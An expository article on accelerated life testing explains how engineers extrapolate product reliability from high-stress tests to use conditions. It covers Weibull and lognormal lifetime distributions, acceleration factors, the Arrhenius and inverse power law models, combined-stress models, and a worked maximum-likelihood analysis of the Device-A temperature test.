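# Accelerated life testing and extrapolating reliability across stress levels

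## What an accelerated life test measures

An accelerated life test makes products fail sooner than they would in ordinary service, so that engineers can estimate how long they will last in normal use. Manufacturers test electronic devices, insulation, adhesives, springs and bearings by running them hotter, at a higher voltage, under a heavier load or more often than a customer would. The purpose is nearly always to save time. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe a communications satellite whose components have to work for 10 or 15 years, while the design and construction schedule may leave only eight months to test them.

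The engineers would learn very little from eight months of testing under service conditions, because almost nothing would fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many units fail, and hardly at all on how many are tested. A test in which 5 units out of 10 fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. Memory chips have failure rates in the range of parts per million per thousand hours. At ten parts per million, a thousand chips running for eight months would produce about 0.06 failures on average.

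In a test of an electronic device reproduced by Escobar and Meeker, the share of units that failed rose quickly with temperature: none of 30 at 10 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The goal was to estimate reliability at 10 °C, the device's intended operating temperature, but all the failures occurred at higher temperatures.

### Failure modes and failure mechanisms

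The *stress* is the variable that engineers raise to make a product fail sooner. It can be temperature, humidity, voltage or mechanical load. The product's *use conditions* are the stress levels at which it will operate.

A *failure mode* is how a unit is seen to fail, and a *failure mechanism* is the physical or chemical process that causes the failure. For example, heat or humidity can speed the growth of a conducting filament across an insulator between two conductors, and the circuit shorts when the filament reaches the other side. The short circuit is the mode, and the filament's growth is the mechanism. One mode can have several mechanisms. A table in *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials* lists both corrosion and errors in the masks used to make the chip as causes of an open circuit, so recording only "open circuit" does not distinguish between them.

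Reliability writing does not always follow the definitions. NIST, for example, switches between "mode" and "mechanism" within the same paragraph. The difference matters in accelerated testing because stress acts on the mechanism, and two units with the same failure mode may have failed through processes that respond quite differently to temperature.

### Describing how a population fails

Units from one production line do not all fail at the same age, so reliability engineers work with a distribution of lifetimes. The *survival function* R(t) is the probability that a unit lasts beyond age t. The *hazard rate* h(t) is the rate of failure at age t among units that have survived to that age. Engineers can estimate the hazard rate for the thirteenth month of service by dividing the number of units that fail in that month by the number still working at its start, and then by the hours in the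 month.

Most tests end before every unit has failed. A *censored unit* is one that had not failed when its observation ended, so only a lower limit on its life is known. All 30 devices at 10 °C were censored. Discarding censored units would leave only the short lives and make the product look worse than it is.

Two families of distribution do most of the work. The first is the Weibull distribution, whose survival function is

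R(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β].

The scale parameter η sets how long lives are without changing the form of the distribution. By age η about 63% of units have failed, whatever the value of β. The shape parameter β governs how the hazard rate moves with age, since

h(t) = (β/η) (t/η)^(β−1).

A worked case makes the role of β plain. Let η be 10 years and compare three shapes:

| Shape β | Hazard rate at 1 year (per year) | Hazard rate at 10 years (per year) | Failed by 1 year | Failed by 10 years |
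|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 27% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.1% | 63% |

When β is below 1, the hazard rate falls, as it does when defective units die early and leave the sound ones. When β equals 1, the hazard rate is constant and the Weibull reduces to the exponential distribution, so an old unit is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. When β is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does when units wear out. A manufacturer offering a one-year warranty would care a great deal which row applied, even though the three populations look identical at ten years.

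The second family is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of life follows a normal distribution. Its shape parameter, σ, is the standard deviation of log life, and its scale parameter is usually the median life, T50.

Both the Weibull and lognormal distributions have a theoretical basis. The Weibull arises when a unit has many similar weak points and fails as soon as the first one does. The lognormal arises when damage accumulates in proportion to the damage already done, as it roughly does in some corrosion, diffusion and crack growth. In practice, the data are often not enough to choose between them. NIST warns that the two can be hard to tell apart in small samples, especially when some units are censored.

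### The time-scaling assumption

The *acceleration factor* (AF) is life at use conditions divided by life at the test stress. If stress does nothing except make the clock run faster, then

T(test) = T(use) / AF,

with the same AF for the units that fail first, the units in the middle and the units that last longest. NIST calls this "true acceleration": high stress produces the same failures that would have occurred in use, only sooner.

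Under pure time scaling, the shape parameter of the life distribution is the same at every stress level. A unit survives t hours on test exactly when its life in use would exceed AF × t hours. If life in use follows a Weibull distribution with scale η and shape β, the survival function on test is therefore exp[−(AF × t/η)^β], which is a Weibull distribution with scale η/AF and the same β. For a lognormal distribution, the median is also divided by AF, and σ is unchanged.

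NIST gives an example of automotive fuel pumps with β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, by which time about 30% of pumps have failed. If a test stress had an AF of 10, the pumps on test would have β = 1.5 and η = 800 hours, and about 30% would fail within 400 hours. But the hazard rate at a given age would be about 32 times as high, because for a Weibull distribution it rises by a factor of AF^β. Dividing a hazard rate measured on test by the AF is therefore safe only when the hazard is constant (β = 1). Otherwise the ages have to be rescaled as well.

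An accelerated life test measures life only at the test stress, so any conclusion about use conditions depends on the acceleration factor (AF). A single AF can convert the entire life distribution only if stress does nothing except rescale time. Under that assumption, the remaining task is to find the AF, for example from the Arrhenius model for temperature or the inverse power law for voltage.

The fuel pumps show how large the error can be. Suppose β is still 1.5 and η is still 8,000 hours in use, but the pumps on test have β = 3 and η = 800 hours. The scale parameters still differ by a factor of ten, so an engineer who compared only typical lives would get an AF of 10. On test, 1% of the pumps fail by about 173 hours. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimated 1% life of 1,730 hours in use, more than four times the true figure of about 373 hours. This error is in the early part of the distribution,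 which matters most for setting warranties and safety margins.

In real data, the Weibull shape parameter β can increase with stress. Escobar and Meeker discuss fatigue tests on a superalloy, in which metal specimens crack under repeated loading. The spread of log lives narrowed as the load increased, which for a Weibull distribution means a larger β. The statistical evidence for this change was not strong, but they still recommend a model that allows for it, because the pattern is typical of fatigue and because assuming a constant shape could lead to overestimates of life at low stress. A changing shape parameter is therefore one of the signs of a new failure mechanism that engineers look for, but it does not prove that one has appeared.

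The statistical assumption that stress rescales time depends on a physical assumption that the same process causes the failures at both stress levels. Each failure mechanism has its own acceleration factor, so when two are active, a rise in temperature may speed up one fivefold and the other a hundredfold. The mixture of failures on test will then differ from the mixture in service.

The satellite component would need an AF of 15 for eight months of testing to cover ten years of service, and an AF of 22.5 to cover fifteen years. Escobar and Meeker cite a remark by R. A. Evans that factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" while much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". This is an experienced observer's rule of thumb, and their own worked examples include a factor of nearly 600 for a failure mechanism in the metal layers of an electronic device.

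### Raising the use rate

Some products can be tested faster without overstress because they spend most of their lives idle. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, the median falls to roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor (AF) is 112/8 = 14, and the median life is about 5,000 loads at either rate.

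Running a product more often than usual requires much less extrapolation than raising the temperature or voltage, because each cycle applies an ordinary load. But the method only works if the number of cycles to failure doesn't depend on the cycling rate, a condition called reciprocity. Escobar and Meeker list several ways this condition can fail. A toaster that doesn't cool between cycles gets hotter than it would in normal use. Certain copier parts survive more cycles when the machine prints faster. Some products also deteriorate while idle, and a test that removes the idle time misses that damage. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos count neglecting idle time among the common pitfalls of accelerated testing.

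Where reciprocity fails, engineers often replace the simple ratio with (test rate/use rate)^p and estimate p from tests at two or more rates. If p were 0.8 for the bearing, the AF would drop from 14 to about 8, and the ten months of testing would equal about seven years of washing instead of twelve.

Products that already run around the clock, such as computer servers, have no idle time to remove, so engineers have to raise the stress. Escobar and Meeker distinguish two ways this can make units fail sooner. Higher temperature or humidity speeds up the chemistry of ageing. Higher voltage or pressure, or a wider temperature swing, brings the load closer to what the unit can withstand, so the unit fails after losing less of its strength. Voltage can do both at once, and in such cases engineers may know too little about the physics to justify any particular formula for the AF.

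### Tests that estimate life and tests that look for weaknesses

The tests described so far are *quantitative* accelerated tests, which are meant to estimate the distribution of lifetimes at use conditions. Engineers running these tests generally know beforehand which failure modes they want to study, and they have a theory or long experience that connects the stress to the failure mechanism.

*Qualitative* tests are instead used to find defects so that engineers can remove them. In the best known, HALT (highly accelerated life testing), engineers expose a few units to rising temperature, strong vibration and rapid thermal cycling until something breaks, then look for the root cause and change the design. Collins, Freels and colleagues found confusion over the name in the engineering literature, along with a conflict between testing to find and remove defects and testing to predict reliability.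 The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, states that HALT is "not even a form of accelerated life testing".

Under the time-scaling assumption, a HALT result cannot be turned into a life estimate. HALT deliberately uses extreme stresses, and according to the National Research Council, its purpose is to find the limits beyond which products fail by mechanisms that don't occur in typical operation. An AF cannot relate such a failure to one in normal use. Even if the mechanism does occur in use, testing at a single severe stress level doesn't show how life changes with stress. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing* points out that infinitely many lines pass through one point, so an analyst needs at least two elevated levels to fit a relationship. And once engineers fix the weakness they found, the failed units no longer represent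 the product that will be sold.

Some practitioners argue that a few units that survive very high stress in HALT have "demonstrated" a certain reliability in normal use. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Thomas, traces this claim to assumptions about how well anyone knows the relationship between stress and the probability of failure. Suppose that five prototypes survive 100 hours of severe stress. This is equivalent to 1,000 hours of normal use if the acceleration factor is 10, or 10,000 hours if it is 100, and the test cannot show which factor is correct.

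HALT needs judgement even when it is used only to find weaknesses, because extreme stress may cause failures that no customer would ever see. Escobar and Meeker report a case from Wayne Nelson's 1990 textbook in which a company made a costly effort to remove such a failure mode. Used with care, HALT can help engineers plan a quantitative test by showing which stresses cause which failures and how high they can safely set each stress.

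## The Arrhenius and inverse power law models

An acceleration factor (AF) links only two stress levels. To predict life at a level where nothing has failed, an engineer needs a formula that gives life at any stress. The Arrhenius model provides one for temperature, and the inverse power law provides one for voltage, pressure and mechanical load. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) names these two models as the most frequent choices in accelerated life testing.

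### Temperature and the Arrhenius model

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed his equation in 1887 to describe how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on temperature:

rate = A exp(−Ea/kT).

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and A is a constant for the reaction. The activation energy Ea, in electronvolts, is the energy that molecules must have to react, and very few have it at any moment. With an Ea of 0.5 eV, the exponential term is about 16 in a billion at 50 °C and about 390 in a billion at 120 °C, so the reaction runs roughly 24 times as fast at the higher temperature.

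Getting from a reaction rate to a product's life takes one more assumption. ReliaSoft's *Arrhenius Relationship* takes life to be proportional to the inverse of the rate, which is reasonable if a unit fails once a fixed amount of chemical change has built up. Doubling the rate then halves the life, and

life = C exp(Ea/kT),

where the constant C absorbs both A and the amount of change that a unit can stand. The AF follows in two steps:

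AF = life at T_use / life at T_test

= C exp(Ea/kT_use) / [C exp(Ea/kT_test)]

= exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Since C cancels, the engineer can calculate the AF without knowing how much damage a unit tolerates. Only Ea is unknown. The temperatures have to be in kelvin because the model depends on distance from absolute zero. Putting 50 and 120 into the formula directly would give an AF of about 10²⁹.

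The same AF can apply even when damage does not build up at a steady pace. Escobar and Meeker show that it holds for a simple reaction that slows as its reactants run out, provided that temperature changes only how fast each unit moves along its path towards failure.

Taking logarithms of the life equation gives

ln(life) = ln C + (Ea/k)(1/T),

which is the equation of a straight line if the horizontal axis is 1/T. The slope is Ea/k. Engineers therefore test at several high temperatures, plot log life against 1/T, read Ea from the slope and extend the line to the use temperature. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), a paper on the electronics of a neutrino detector, describes this as the common way to obtain an activation energy. The slope can also be negative. ReliaSoft gives the example of plasma-filled bulbs, for which cold is the harsher stress.

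The rule of thumb that ageing doubles in speed for every 10 °C rise does not account for the reciprocal scale. Under the Arrhenius model, a process that doubles in speed between 50 °C and 60 °C has an Ea of about 0.64 eV, and it speeds up by only 1.6 times between 110 °C and 120 °C. For a test at 120 °C of a product used at 50 °C, the rule gives an AF of 2⁷, or 128, while the Arrhenius model with this Ea gives 61.

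Few products fail through a single one-step reaction. Suppose moisture seeps slowly through an adhesive, then reacts quickly with the bond underneath. The seepage limits the overall rate, so the slope of the plot depends almost entirely on the activation energy of diffusion, not that of the reaction. When no single step dominates, the slope is a blend of several energies. Escobar and Meeker therefore prefer the term *quasi-activation energy* for the fitted value in most accelerated tests. They add that engineers can rarely verify that one step controls the process over the full temperature range. The line may also bend, as it can above 40 °C in the storage tests discussed in *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026).

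### How an error in the activation energy grows

Escobar and Meeker work through the case of an adhesive-bonded power element, designed to run at 50 °C, that engineers propose to test at 120 °C. Experience with the product suggests an activation energy somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. In kelvin the temperatures are 323.15 and 393.15, so

(1/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test) = 11,605 × (0.0030945 − 0.0025436) = 6.39 per eV,

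and AF = exp(6.39 × Ea). The table gives the results for the proposed test, along with a milder test at 80 °C for comparison.

| Activation energy | AF for a test at 120 °C | AF for a test at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | 6.2 |

If half the elements failed within 1,000 hours at 120 °C, their median life in use could be from a year and a half to more than five years. Because Ea is in the exponent, an error of 0.1 eV multiplies or divides the AF by 1.9, whatever the true Ea. Testing at 80 °C would reduce the uncertainty, since the highest AF in that column is less than twice the lowest, but the test would take roughly five times as long.

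Estimating Ea from test data can also introduce error. Suppose that the true Ea is 0.5 eV, and that engineers estimate it by comparing median lives at 100 °C and 120 °C. The life at 100 °C should be 2.2 times the life at 120 °C. If the measured ratio is 10% too high by chance, the estimate of Ea rises to 0.56 eV and the AF to 36, which is 47% too high. The two test temperatures are much closer together on the 1/T scale than the test and use temperatures are, so a small error in the line's slope becomes a large error at the use temperature. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization for LED Lighting* (2026) makes a related criticism of LED testing, that an AF alone gives no indication of its uncertainty.

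Some engineers take Ea from a handbook and test at one temperature. ReliaSoft points out that the assumed activation energy then determines the AF, regardless of the test results. According to NIST, Ea typically ranges from 0.3 or 0.4 eV up to 1.5 eV or more, depending on the materials and the failure mechanism. For the power element's temperatures, an Ea of 0.3 eV would give an AF of 7, and 1.5 eV would give an AF of more than 14,000. A handbook value is useful only if it applies to the mechanism that causes the failures.

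### Voltage and the inverse power law

For stresses other than temperature, the usual starting point is the inverse power law. For voltage it takes the form

life = K/V^n,

where K and n are constants for the material and its failure mechanism. Taking logarithms gives log(life) = log K − n log V, so the plot is a straight line with slope −n when both axes are logarithmic. K cancels from the acceleration factor, just as C does in the Arrhenius model:

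AF = (V_test/V_use)^n.

Only the ratio of the two voltages matters.

The law has a simple physical motivation in electrical insulation. Every piece of insulation has a *dielectric strength*, the highest voltage stress (voltage per unit of thickness) that it can withstand, and this strength declines with age. The insulation breaks down when its strength falls to the level of the voltage stress across it. Escobar and Meeker suppose that strength falls as a power of age:

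strength at age t = δ/t^(1/n),

where δ varies from unit to unit. Setting the strength equal to V and solving for t gives a life of (δ/V)^n, which is the inverse power law with K = δ^n.

This picture also explains why a modest rise in voltage can shorten life so much. If n is 9, insulation loses only about 7% of its strength each time its age doubles. A unit that fails at a strength of 120 instead of 170 must lose a further 29% of its strength, which takes a very long time at that rate.

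Higher voltage may speed up the decline as well. If the rate of decline rises as V^b, the result is still an inverse power law, but with exponent n + b. Life data alone yield only the sum, so an engineer cannot tell from a good fit which of the two effects is present.

The generator-bar insulation that Escobar and Meeker describe shows the law in use. The insulation was a new mica-based design, intended to run at 120 volts per millimetre (V/mm). Engineers tested 15 electrodes at each of five levels from 170 to 220 V/mm for 6,480 hours, about nine months. They wanted to know the ages by which 1% and 5% of the insulation would fail in use. The estimate of n was 9. For a test at 170 V/mm, the ratio of stresses is 170/120 = 1.417, and the AF depends on the exponent as follows:

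| Exponent n | AF from 170 to 120 V/mm | AF from 190 to 120 V/mm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 9 | 23 | 63 |
| 11 | 46 | 157 |

None of the 15 electrodes at 170 V/mm failed. That is equivalent to about 17 years without a failure at 120 V/mm if n = 9, 8 years if n = 7, and 34 years if n = 11. All 36 failures occurred at 190 V/mm or above, so the information about when the insulation fails comes from levels where the extrapolation is longer and n matters more, as the last column shows.

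### How much theory supports each model

ReliaSoft calls the Arrhenius model physics-based, but NIST calls it empirically based, and the *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook* (Lindsey, 2024) places it under empirical methods, together with the inverse power law. Both descriptions are partly right, because Arrhenius found his equation by observation and Henry Eyring later derived a very similar one from chemical theory and quantum mechanics. The theory gives a reason to expect the exponential form and gives Ea a physical meaning. But it covers a simple reaction, and it does not show that a particular capacitor or adhesive will age like a simple reaction.

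The inverse power law has less theoretical support than the Arrhenius model. Escobar and Meeker say that engineers use it mainly because it has often described certain kinds of test data well. They show how the law could arise from declining dielectric strength, but they assume that the strength falls as a power of the insulation's age. They also acknowledge that their argument is not based on knowledge of what happens to the insulation at the molecular level.

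An engineer can compare the Arrhenius slope from a life test with the reaction's activation energy, which chemists can measure separately. An inverse power law exponent, such as 9 for mica insulation, has no such independent meaning, so the engineer can only compare it with exponents from similar insulation. Long experience can make up for a lack of theory, though, and confidence in the Arrhenius model also rests partly on experience. Escobar and Meeker quote Wayne Nelson as saying that in some applications, such as motor insulation, a poor fit means that "the data are suspect rather than the relationship".

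### The Eyring model and models for combined stresses

Eyring's equation for temperature multiplies the Arrhenius rate by T^m, where m is usually between 0 and 1. The extra factor makes little practical difference because the estimate of Ea changes to offset it. Escobar and Meeker consider a metal-layer failure mechanism with an Ea of 1.2 eV, for a device used at 90 °C and tested at 160 °C. With Ea fixed, the Arrhenius AF is 491 and the Eyring AF with m = 1 is 586, or 19% higher. In practice, engineers estimate Ea from the data. Test results near 160 °C that gave 1.2 eV under the Arrhenius model would give about 1.16 eV under the Eyring model and an AF of about 483, slightly below the Arrhenius figure.

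The Eyring model is more useful as a framework for adding other stresses. In its general form, each new stress adds a term for its own effect and another for its interaction with temperature. NIST counts five parameters for temperature plus one other stress, and two more for each stress after that. Most models in use leave out the interactions, so engineers can calculate a separate AF for each stress and multiply them. The first two models in the next table, for example, multiply an Arrhenius term by an inverse power term. The third is for repeated heating and cooling.

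| Model | Stress | Life | Typical failure mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's equation | Temperature and current density J | A J^(−n) exp(Ea/kT) | Electromigration in metal conductors |
| Peck's relationship | Temperature and relative humidity RH | A RH^(−n) exp(Ea/kT) | Corrosion in packaged electronics |
| Coffin–Manson | Temperature swing ΔT | δ/ΔT^β cycles | Cracking of solder and other metals |

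*Black's equation* describes electromigration, in which electrons flowing through a thin metal line push atoms along until a gap opens and breaks the circuit. NIST gives typical values of about 2 for n and 0.5 to 1.2 eV for Ea. If engineers double the current density and raise the temperature from 100 °C to 200 °C, with n = 2 and Ea = 0.7 eV, the current contributes a factor of 4 and the temperature a factor of about 100, for an AF of about 400.

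The exponent n in Black's equation has more physical support than the exponent for insulation. Dingari and Heskett (2026), in *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines*, cite models in which n is 2 when gap formation is the slow step and 1 when gap growth is. They also report that engineers found exponents of 3.0 to 3.4 for aluminium electrodes in silicon-carbide power devices, and extrapolated life over a hundredfold range of current with a fixed exponent. Over that range, the difference between 3.0 and 3.4 changes the predicted life by a factor of about six.

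An extrapolation can be wrong even when the exponent n is close to its expected value. In Dingari and Heskett's simulations of aluminium lines containing 2% copper, n stayed close to 2, but a fit at 250–300 °C overestimated the median time for a gap to form at 150 °C by up to 2.3 times. Less copper dissolves in the aluminium at lower temperatures, and Black's equation has no term for that.

*Peck's relationship* replaces current with humidity. If n were 3, testing at 85% relative humidity instead of 50% would shorten life by a factor of (85/50)³, or about 5, before any effect of temperature. For most mechanisms, Escobar and Meeker recommend using relative humidity, which is the amount of water vapour in the air as a share of the most the air can hold at that temperature. An engineer who used vapour pressure instead could find a strong interaction between heat and moisture that came only from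 the choice of measure. Some products fail by drying out, and these need a test in dry air.

The *Coffin–Manson* model expresses life in temperature cycles instead of hours. Each time a device warms up and cools down, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, and the repeated strain eventually cracks them. The number of cycles to failure is inversely proportional to a power of the temperature swing. Escobar and Meeker report that the exponent is typically about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encloses integrated circuits, so doubling the swing would divide the number of cycles by about 4 for the metals and about 32 for the plastic.

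ReliaSoft's *Inverse Power Law Relationship* points out that this simple form does not account for how quickly the temperature changes or how far the material relaxes or creeps under load. In its example, testers bend six paper clips back and forth through 90° and another six through 180° until they break, then predict how many 45° bends a clip will survive. The prediction is valid only if they bend the clips at the same speed every time.

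An extended version of Coffin–Manson adds an Arrhenius term for the highest temperature in the cycle and a term for the frequency of cycling. With the frequency exponent that NIST gives as typical, the number of cycles to failure rises with the cube root of the frequency. A solder joint cycled 24 times a day on test would survive nearly three times as many cycles as one cycled once a day in service, so an engineer who ignored frequency would overestimate the joint's life in service.

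### Choosing a model

To choose a model, engineers first examine failed units, from service if there are any, and identify the failure mechanism. A crack in a solder joint suggests the Coffin–Manson model, and a gap in a metal line suggests Black's equation, though both can cause an open circuit.

The choice of model also depends on the stress that drives the failure mechanism. HBK's *accelerated testing data analysis without a known physical failure model* describes a device that fails only when heat starts a void in the material and moisture is also present. An Arrhenius test in a dry oven would miss this failure, so the engineers need a model with both temperature and humidity.

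Engineers then look for earlier tests in which a model worked for the same mechanism. Semiconductor engineers can consult JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), an industry catalogue of failure mechanisms and their activation energies or acceleration factors. Escobar and Meeker also recommend the proceedings of the annual International Reliability Physics Symposium.

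Sources differ on how much the test data should determine the choice of model. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Statistical Analysis of Accelerated Service Life Data* advises basing it mainly on how well the model fits and whether its projections are reasonable, with theory as further justification. Escobar and Meeker put knowledge of the mechanism first, and they warn that test data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model.

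The generator bar data support Escobar and Meeker. For voltage, NIST lists an alternative to the inverse power law, an exponential model in which log life falls linearly with voltage itself. If both models give the same lives at 190 and 220 V/mm, their predictions between those stresses differ by at most 3%, which is too little for any affordable test to detect. But at 120 V/mm, the power law predicts nearly three times the life that the exponential model does. *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (2025) shows that the Arrhenius, inverse power and exponential models all use the same straight-line equation for log life, each with a different transformation of the stress.

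Adding terms to improve a model's fit can make its extrapolation worse. Escobar and Meeker describe an analysis in which statisticians added an interaction between temperature and current because it improved the fit at the highest test levels. The model then predicted that the devices would fail sooner in normal use than on test.

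## From test data to a failure rate at use conditions

Engineers estimate the constants in an acceleration model, usually from a test that ends while many units are still working. They choose the stress levels, divide the units among them and set a stopping time. Then they fit the model to the results and use it to calculate the probability of failure in service.

The electronic device tested at 10, 40, 60 and 80 °C, which Escobar and Meeker call Device-A, illustrates each step. The experimenters wanted to know whether it would meet its failure-rate objective through 10,000 and 30,000 hours (about 14 months and three and a half years) at its operating temperature of 10 °C. They ran 30 units at 10 °C and 135 at the higher temperatures for 5,000 hours. Of these, 33 failed, all at the higher temperatures.

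### Planning the test

Two elevated stress levels are enough to fit a straight line, but a third level is needed to check whether the relationship is curved. Plans designed only for statistical precision tend to include few units at the middle level. In a worked example from the statistics package Minitab, an engineer has 100 units and wants to estimate reliability at 45 degrees. The optimum plan puts 63 units at 85 degrees, 33 at 125 and only 4 at 105, which is too few to reveal much about any curvature.

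A common compromise is the 4:2:1 plan, which ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* credits to Meeker and Hahn. With 140 units, the engineer tests 80 at the lowest stress, 40 at the middle and 20 at the highest. Software then finds where to set the lowest level for the most precise estimate, and the engineer can move that level closer to use conditions to shorten the extrapolation.

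The lowest stress level needs the most units because the smallest share will fail there and because those failures occur closest to use conditions. Meeker and colleagues list equal allocation among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. If the Device-A experimenters had divided their 135 heated units equally, with 45 at each temperature, the model they eventually fitted implies that about 70 units would have failed instead of 33. The estimate of failures by 30,000 hours at 10 °C would still have been slightly less precise, because most of the extra failures would have occurred at 80 °C, the temperature farthest from 10 °C.

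Choosing the stress levels involves a similar trade-off. According to ReliaWiki's *Accelerated Life Test Plans*, higher stress makes a test more efficient by producing more failures, but it requires extrapolating further to use conditions. The highest level must also stay below the point where a new failure mechanism appears.

The stopping time determines how much of the product's life the test covers. At 40 °C, Device-A ages about 12 times as fast as at 10 °C, so 5,000 hours on test correspond to about 59,000 hours in use, well past the 30,000 hours in question. If the experimenters had stopped at 2,000 hours, they would still have had 13 of their 14 failures at 80 °C, but only 2 of the 10 at 40 °C. The 40 °C test would also have covered less than 24,000 hours of use, so they would have had to extrapolate in age as well as temperature.

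Some tests stop after a set number of failures instead of a set time. Others stop at whichever comes first, as in one of the schemes analysed in *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data*. That rule limits the cost of a test, but the engineers may record very few failures.

### Fitting the life distribution and the stress model together

Only 10% of the devices at 40 °C failed before the test ended, so an analyst can't simply draw a line through the observed median lives at each temperature. When the survivors are included, the Arrhenius model gives an estimated activation energy of 0.63 eV and a median life at 10 °C of 212,000 hours. Using only the failed units gives medians of about 3,300 hours at 40 °C and 1,040 hours at 80 °C, which lead to estimates of 0.27 eV and about 9,700 hours at 10 °C.

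The standard way to include them is *maximum likelihood*. The analyst takes a candidate set of constants for the model, calculates how probable the observed results would be if those constants were correct, and searches for the set that makes the results most probable. Each failed unit contributes the probability density of failing at the age when it failed. Each censored unit contributes the probability of surviving to the age when its observation ended. The likelihood L is the product of all these contributions:

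L = ∏ f(tᵢ; Tᵢ) × ∏ R(tⱼ; Tⱼ).

The first product covers the failed units and the second covers the censored ones. R is the survival function, f is the density (the hazard rate multiplied by R), t is a unit's age at failure or at the end of observation, and T is its test temperature. If engineers inspect the units only now and then, they know the interval in which each failure occurred but not the exact time. Each failed unit then contributes its probability of failing within that interval (Johnson and Shirley, 2013).

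The 90 survivors at 40 °C strongly affect the result. If the median life at 40 °C were 5,000 hours, each would have had a 50% chance of surviving the test, and the chance that all 90 did would be about 1 in 10²⁷. Under the best-fitting constants, each had about a 90% chance, and the chance that all 90 survived is about 1 in 8,000. The search therefore moves towards much longer lives at 40 °C than it would with the failure times alone.

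For Device-A, the analysts assumed that lives at each temperature follow a lognormal distribution. They also assumed that the median follows the Arrhenius model and that σ, the spread of log lives, is the same at every temperature. The model then has only three constants: σ, the activation energy Ea and ln C, which sets the height of the line. All four groups of devices help estimate each constant. The 80 °C group, where nearly every unit failed, gives information about σ that the 40 °C group could not provide alone.

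ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model* reproduces the failure times and the estimates from Meeker and Escobar's 1998 textbook:

| Constant | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ea | 0.628 eV | 0.47 to 0.79 eV |
| ln C | −13.47 | −19.1 to −7.8 |
| σ | 0.98 | 0.75 to 1.28 |

The interval for ln C corresponds to a factor of about 80,000 in life, but errors in ln C and Ea almost cancel within the range of the data, because a steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass through the same points. Combining the ends of the two intervals at random would give lines that miss the data altogether. The calculation of uncertainty at a given temperature therefore has to include the correlation between the errors.

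The next step is to compare the fitted model with the results.

| Temperature | Units | Failed by 5,000 hours | Failures expected from the model | Fitted median life (hours) | AF relative to 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 | 0.002 | 212,000 | 1 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 18,000 | 12 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 | 10.9 | 4,500 | 48 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 | 13.7 | 1,300 | 164 |

The expected and observed failures agree closely at all three elevated temperatures, so the data give no obvious reason to reject the Arrhenius line.

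### Estimating failures at 10 °C

At 10 °C, 1/kT is 40.985 per eV, and the fitted line gives

ln(median life) = −13.469 + 0.6279 × 40.985 = 12.27,

or about 212,000 hours. To find the probability of failure by 30,000 hours, the analyst measures how far that age lies below the median on the log scale, in units of σ:

(ln 30,000 − 12.27)/0.98 = −2.00.

A normal distribution has 2.3% of its probability below that point, so the model predicts that 2.3% of devices will fail by 30,000 hours. The same calculation for 10,000 hours gives −3.12 and a failure probability of 0.09%. The analyst can also reverse the calculation to estimate when a given share of devices will have failed. For 1%, this is about 21,700 hours, or two and a half years.

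Statistical software carries out this step directly. In JMP's *Example of an Arrhenius Accelerated Failure Lognormal Model* (2026), the user enters the transformed temperature for 10 °C and the two ages, and the program returns survival probabilities with confidence intervals. Applying the usual large-sample approximation to the Device-A failure times gives these results:

| Age at 10 °C | Estimated share failed | Approximate 95% interval |
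|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 0.09% | 0.004% to 1.0% |
| 30,000 hours | 2.3% | 0.2% to 12% |

The upper limits are several times the estimates, partly because the most relevant data contain few failures and partly because the acceleration factor (AF) is uncertain. With an AF of about 12, 30,000 hours at 10 °C correspond to about 2,550 hours at 40 °C. Only 2 of the 100 devices at 40 °C had failed by then, at 1,298 and 1,390 hours, which agrees well with the 2.3% estimate. Across the interval for Ea, the AF ranges from about 6 to 22, so the equivalent age at 40 °C could be anywhere from 1,350 to 4,700 hours. One device had failed by 1,350 hours and eight had failed by 4,700 hours.

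On this evidence, a manufacturer could not claim with 95% confidence to meet an objective of at most 5% failures by 30,000 hours, even though the estimated percentage is less than half that. It could safely claim to meet an objective of at most 5% by 10,000 hours, provided that the model is right.

The 30 devices at 10 °C contribute almost nothing to these estimates. The fitted model gives each a 99.99% chance of surviving 5,000 hours, so their survival does little to distinguish between plausible sets of constants. Removing them changes the standard error of the log median at 10 °C by less than 0.1%.

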